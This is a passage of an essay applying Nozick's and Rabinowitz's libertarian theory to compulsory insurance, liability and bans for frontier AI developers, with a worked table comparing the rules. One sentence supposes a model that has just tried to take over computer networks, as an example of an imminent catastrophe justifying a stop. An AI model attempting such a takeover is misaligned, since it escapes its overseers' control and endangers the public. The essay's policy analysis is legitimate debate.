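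Nozick argued that if the state forbids uninsured people to act, it must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages, and some poor people could then use the money to buy insurance. This "amounts to public provision of special liability insurance", a result he was surprised to reach from libertarian principles. He did not say that the ban itself would be legitimate. The compensation would do little for small AI developers, because a founder who can earn a normal living in some other way is not disadvantaged in Nozick's sense.

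Rabinowitz doubted that the public insurance would appear even for drivers. A minimal state cannot tax people to pay for it without violating their rights. Suppose that insuring the poor drivers in a town costs $500,000 a year, and that 10,000 residents each value the added safety at $200. Each would gain by paying a $50 share, but would gain more if the others covered the whole cost. Some might therefore refuse to pay, and the scheme could fail.

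A protective agency might instead sell a more expensive policy that also compensates its customers if an uninsured driver injures them. Rabinowitz thought customers might prefer to buy ordinary accident insurance with a large deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays, and sue the driver for the deductible. A libertarian who opposes taxes cannot count on subsidies to keep small developers in business, so an insurance requirement will favour large developers unless lawmakers set the required sum low enough for small ones to meet.

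### Who may set the sum?

Nozick's state has no rights that individuals lack. It can enforce its own judgement because it is the strongest protective agency, but it has no special authority to decide what is right. It should therefore require a company to prove only that it could pay for the losses of the state's own customers, because that is all they could have demanded for themselves. Suppose an accident would cost each of the world's eight billion people $12.50, or $100bn in total. On this reasoning, a minimal state with 340 million customers could require proof of only about $4bn. Foreigners would have to rely on their own states or agencies to demand the rest.

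Somebody must also estimate what each person could lose, and people will disagree. Rabinowitz argued that risks of this kind are a problem for everyone in an area, and that the solution is public rules. Since no individual has the right to make such rules for everyone, he thought a state needs special procedures, probably democratic ones, to choose who may. He stressed that this argument alone does not require the state to do more than protect people from force, theft and fraud. But a libertarian who accepts it gives up Nozick's claim that the state has no special rights.

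A ban raises the same problem, because an official or legislature must decide that the danger is too great. If the state waits for lawsuits, nobody has to estimate the loss until it has happened. The difficulty of setting the sum is therefore another reason to prefer lawsuits, but not a reason to prefer a ban to insurance.

### Harms that money cannot repair

Nozick asked why the law should not let people cross any boundary as long as they pay full compensation afterwards. He answered that such a rule treats people as means and burdens them with the knowledge that someone may upset their plans at any time. He added that some injuries may be impossible to compensate, and that for the others, a person who crosses a boundary cannot be sure he can afford the compensation. Nozick then asked, "Will one be able to insure against this contingency?"

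Insurance addresses only the worry that the company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. No policy, however large, can bring back the dead or change the fact that the company has used people without their consent.

Nozick was discussing acts that a person knows will, or might well, cross someone's boundary. He did not want to punish every accidental crossing, because then even well-intentioned people could never be sure of escaping punishment. A developer whose own tests show a serious chance of catastrophe has acted knowingly in this sense, but one that tested carefully and had no reason to expect trouble probably has not.

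Nozick also argued that compensation leaves out fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke his arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour was lucky. But if a stranger tells her that he may break her arm next month and will pay her $2,000 if he does, she will probably spend the month afraid. If he leaves her alone, she receives nothing for that fear. Insurance for AI accidents has the same gap, because it pays people who are harmed but not people who spend years expecting harm. Nozick noted that people may not fear an unlikely harm, so the strength of this argument depends on how afraid of AI people are.

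These reasons suggest that a libertarian should return to a ban for the worst AI risks. The only way to protect people's right not to be killed is to prevent the killing. The case for insurance assumes that money can adequately replace what victims lose, but a company's ability to pay does not show that it can make up for their deaths. For the risk of extinction, a rule that made developers prove they could pay whatever courts would later award would require no insurance, because there would be no courts and no awards.

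But cars, railways and aircraft also kill people whom nobody can compensate, and libertarians do not want to ban them. Nozick suggested that people could be paid for a risk of death while they are alive, by selling the right to whatever damages their estates would collect if an accident killed them. Suppose that a developer's model gives each person a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in the next year, and that the law awards $10m for a life. The right to that award is worth up to $1,000, and a firm buying many of these rights might pay $900 for each. As Nozick acknowledged, the money would not fully compensate those who died, but everybody at risk would receive something they could spend.

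The price people could get for selling their right to compensation depends on the developer's ability to pay. If victims could expect to recover only 20 cents in the dollar, a right otherwise worth $1,000 would be worth at most $200. Compulsory insurance could therefore make the right more valuable. But it could not do so for a disaster that killed a million people, because awards of $10m each would come to $10tn, about nine times the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers. Nor could it do so for human extinction, which would leave no buyer or court.

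Rabinowitz argued that, on Nozick's principles, a single person could forbid any act that put him at risk of death and made him afraid, provided that he compensated anyone whom the ban disadvantaged. He expected people to use this power rarely, partly because others could retaliate with bans of their own. But a frontier developer could do little to retaliate, since most people do nothing comparably dangerous. One frightened person could therefore shut the company down, and would probably owe it no compensation. A libertarian who wants to ban the worst AI risks needs a standard for serious risk that does not depend on one person's fear.

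An exception for catastrophes might justify a ban. Nozick left open whether people may violate rights to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Warren thinks that people may kill a mad scientist to stop him from destroying the world with a machine he built, but may not torture an innocent child to stop blackmailers from destroying it. Like the scientist, an AI developer has created the danger, but the developer does not want the catastrophe. The exception also covers only imminent catastrophes. It would support stopping the release of a model that had just tried to take over computer networks, but it gives little support to a permanent ban on training models with a 1% yearly chance of disaster.

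Money cannot bring back the dead, but this is equally true of road accidents, so it is not enough to justify a ban. The argument for a ban is convincing when the chance of disaster is well above what people tolerate from ordinary useful activities and nobody could compensate them even for bearing the risk. A risk of extinction or millions of deaths meets the second condition. Whether any AI system meets the first is a factual question that cannot be settled by the theory of rights.

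### Insurance kept only as a deterrent

Trout defends compulsory insurance against smaller catastrophes partly because the precautions developers take would also make extinction less likely. A libertarian can object that the requirement, so far as it aims to prevent extinction, has nothing to do with anyone's right to compensation. The policy would never pay out for extinction, so for this purpose the premium resembles a tax.

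Nozick also rejected the utilitarian version of deterrence, which sets penalties by comparing the unhappiness they cause with the unhappiness they prevent. He called it bizarre that, on this view, the state should not raise a penalty to save many victims if the increase would hurt criminals even slightly more than it helped everyone else. A state that set an insurance premium only to produce the best total result would be making the same kind of calculation.

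But deterrence can also protect rights. If people may forbid a dangerous activity, and an insurance requirement would reduce the danger to a level they must tolerate, the requirement protects their right not to be killed while using less force than a ban. This defence depends on insurance making the developer safer, as risk-based premiums did for owners of fuel tanks. There is no similar evidence for frontier AI.

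Direct safety rules, such as requiring developers to guard their models against theft or test them before release, might protect the same right more reliably. If the purpose is no longer compensation, a libertarian has no special reason to choose insurance over such rules, and should prefer whichever protects people adequately with the least force.

### Three rules for one company

Suppose a company worth $20bn earns $2bn a year from a dangerous activity, before paying any damages or premiums. Insurers will sell it up to $20bn of cover at twice the expected payout. Under a ban, it gives up the $2bn a year. Under an insurance requirement, it must show that its assets and insurance together would pay for an accident. Under liability alone, it carries on and victims sue afterwards. In the table, we assume the company cares only about average cost. The last column gives the rule that best respects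 the victims' rights while using no more force than necessary.

| Yearly risk | Liability alone | Ban unless insured | Rule to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of $15bn of harm | Victims recover everything | Company shows its accounts and carries on | Liability alone |
| 1% chance of $35bn | Victims recover 57 cents in the dollar | Company buys $15bn of cover for $300m a year, and victims recover everything | Ban unless insured |
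| 8% chance of $35bn | Company carries on, and victims recover 57 cents | Company closes, because cover would cost $2.4bn | Ban unless insured, which has the same effect as a ban |
| 1% chance of $100bn | Victims recover 20 cents | Company closes, because nobody sells $80bn of cover | Ban, unless the company can raise the money |
| One-in-a-million chance of $100bn | Victims recover 20 cents | Company closes for the same reason | Liability, with as much cover as insurers sell |
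| 1% chance of a million deaths | Estates and relatives share what the company has | Company carries on if it can pay whatever courts award | Ban |

The answer changes when the harm exceeds $20bn, the most the company can pay itself, and again above $40bn, the most it can pay with insurance. Between those points, an insurance requirement can protect victims fully without stopping the company. Above $40bn, the requirement stops the company however small the risk, so a one-in-a-million chance needs different treatment. A one-in-a-million annual chance of $100bn in harm has an expected harm of only $100,000 a year. The company could buy $20bn of cover for about $40,000 a year, and victims of an accident would then recover 40 cents in the dollar from the insurance and the company's own money.

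If the harm is $35bn, whether the company can afford insurance depends on how likely the accident is. At a 1% chance, it pays $300m a year for cover and expects to lose another $200m a year of its own money, which leaves $1.5bn of its $2bn earnings. Above 4%, these costs exceed its earnings and it closes. Between 4% and about 5.7%, the insurers' mark-up closes a business that earns enough to pay for all the harm it causes on average. Under liability alone, the company would keep operating until the chance reached 10%, well past the point where the activity cost other people more than it earned.

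Whether insurers sell enough cover matters most when there is a 1% chance of $100bn in harm. If they sold the missing $80bn at the same mark-up, the company would pay $1.6bn a year, keep about $200m, and be able to compensate every victim, so there would be no need for a ban. Without that cover, an economist might still allow the activity, since it earns $2bn a year and does $1bn of expected harm. A libertarian who follows Nozick can refuse, because $800m of that expected harm each year would be uncompensated and fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Rothbard would let the company carry on in every case in the table, and let the victims collect what they could afterwards.

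Insurance of $20bn adds only a tenth to what victims could collect from a developer with $200bn. Requiring insurance may therefore be a real alternative to a ban for smaller developers, but for the largest ones the choice is mostly between liability alone and a ban.
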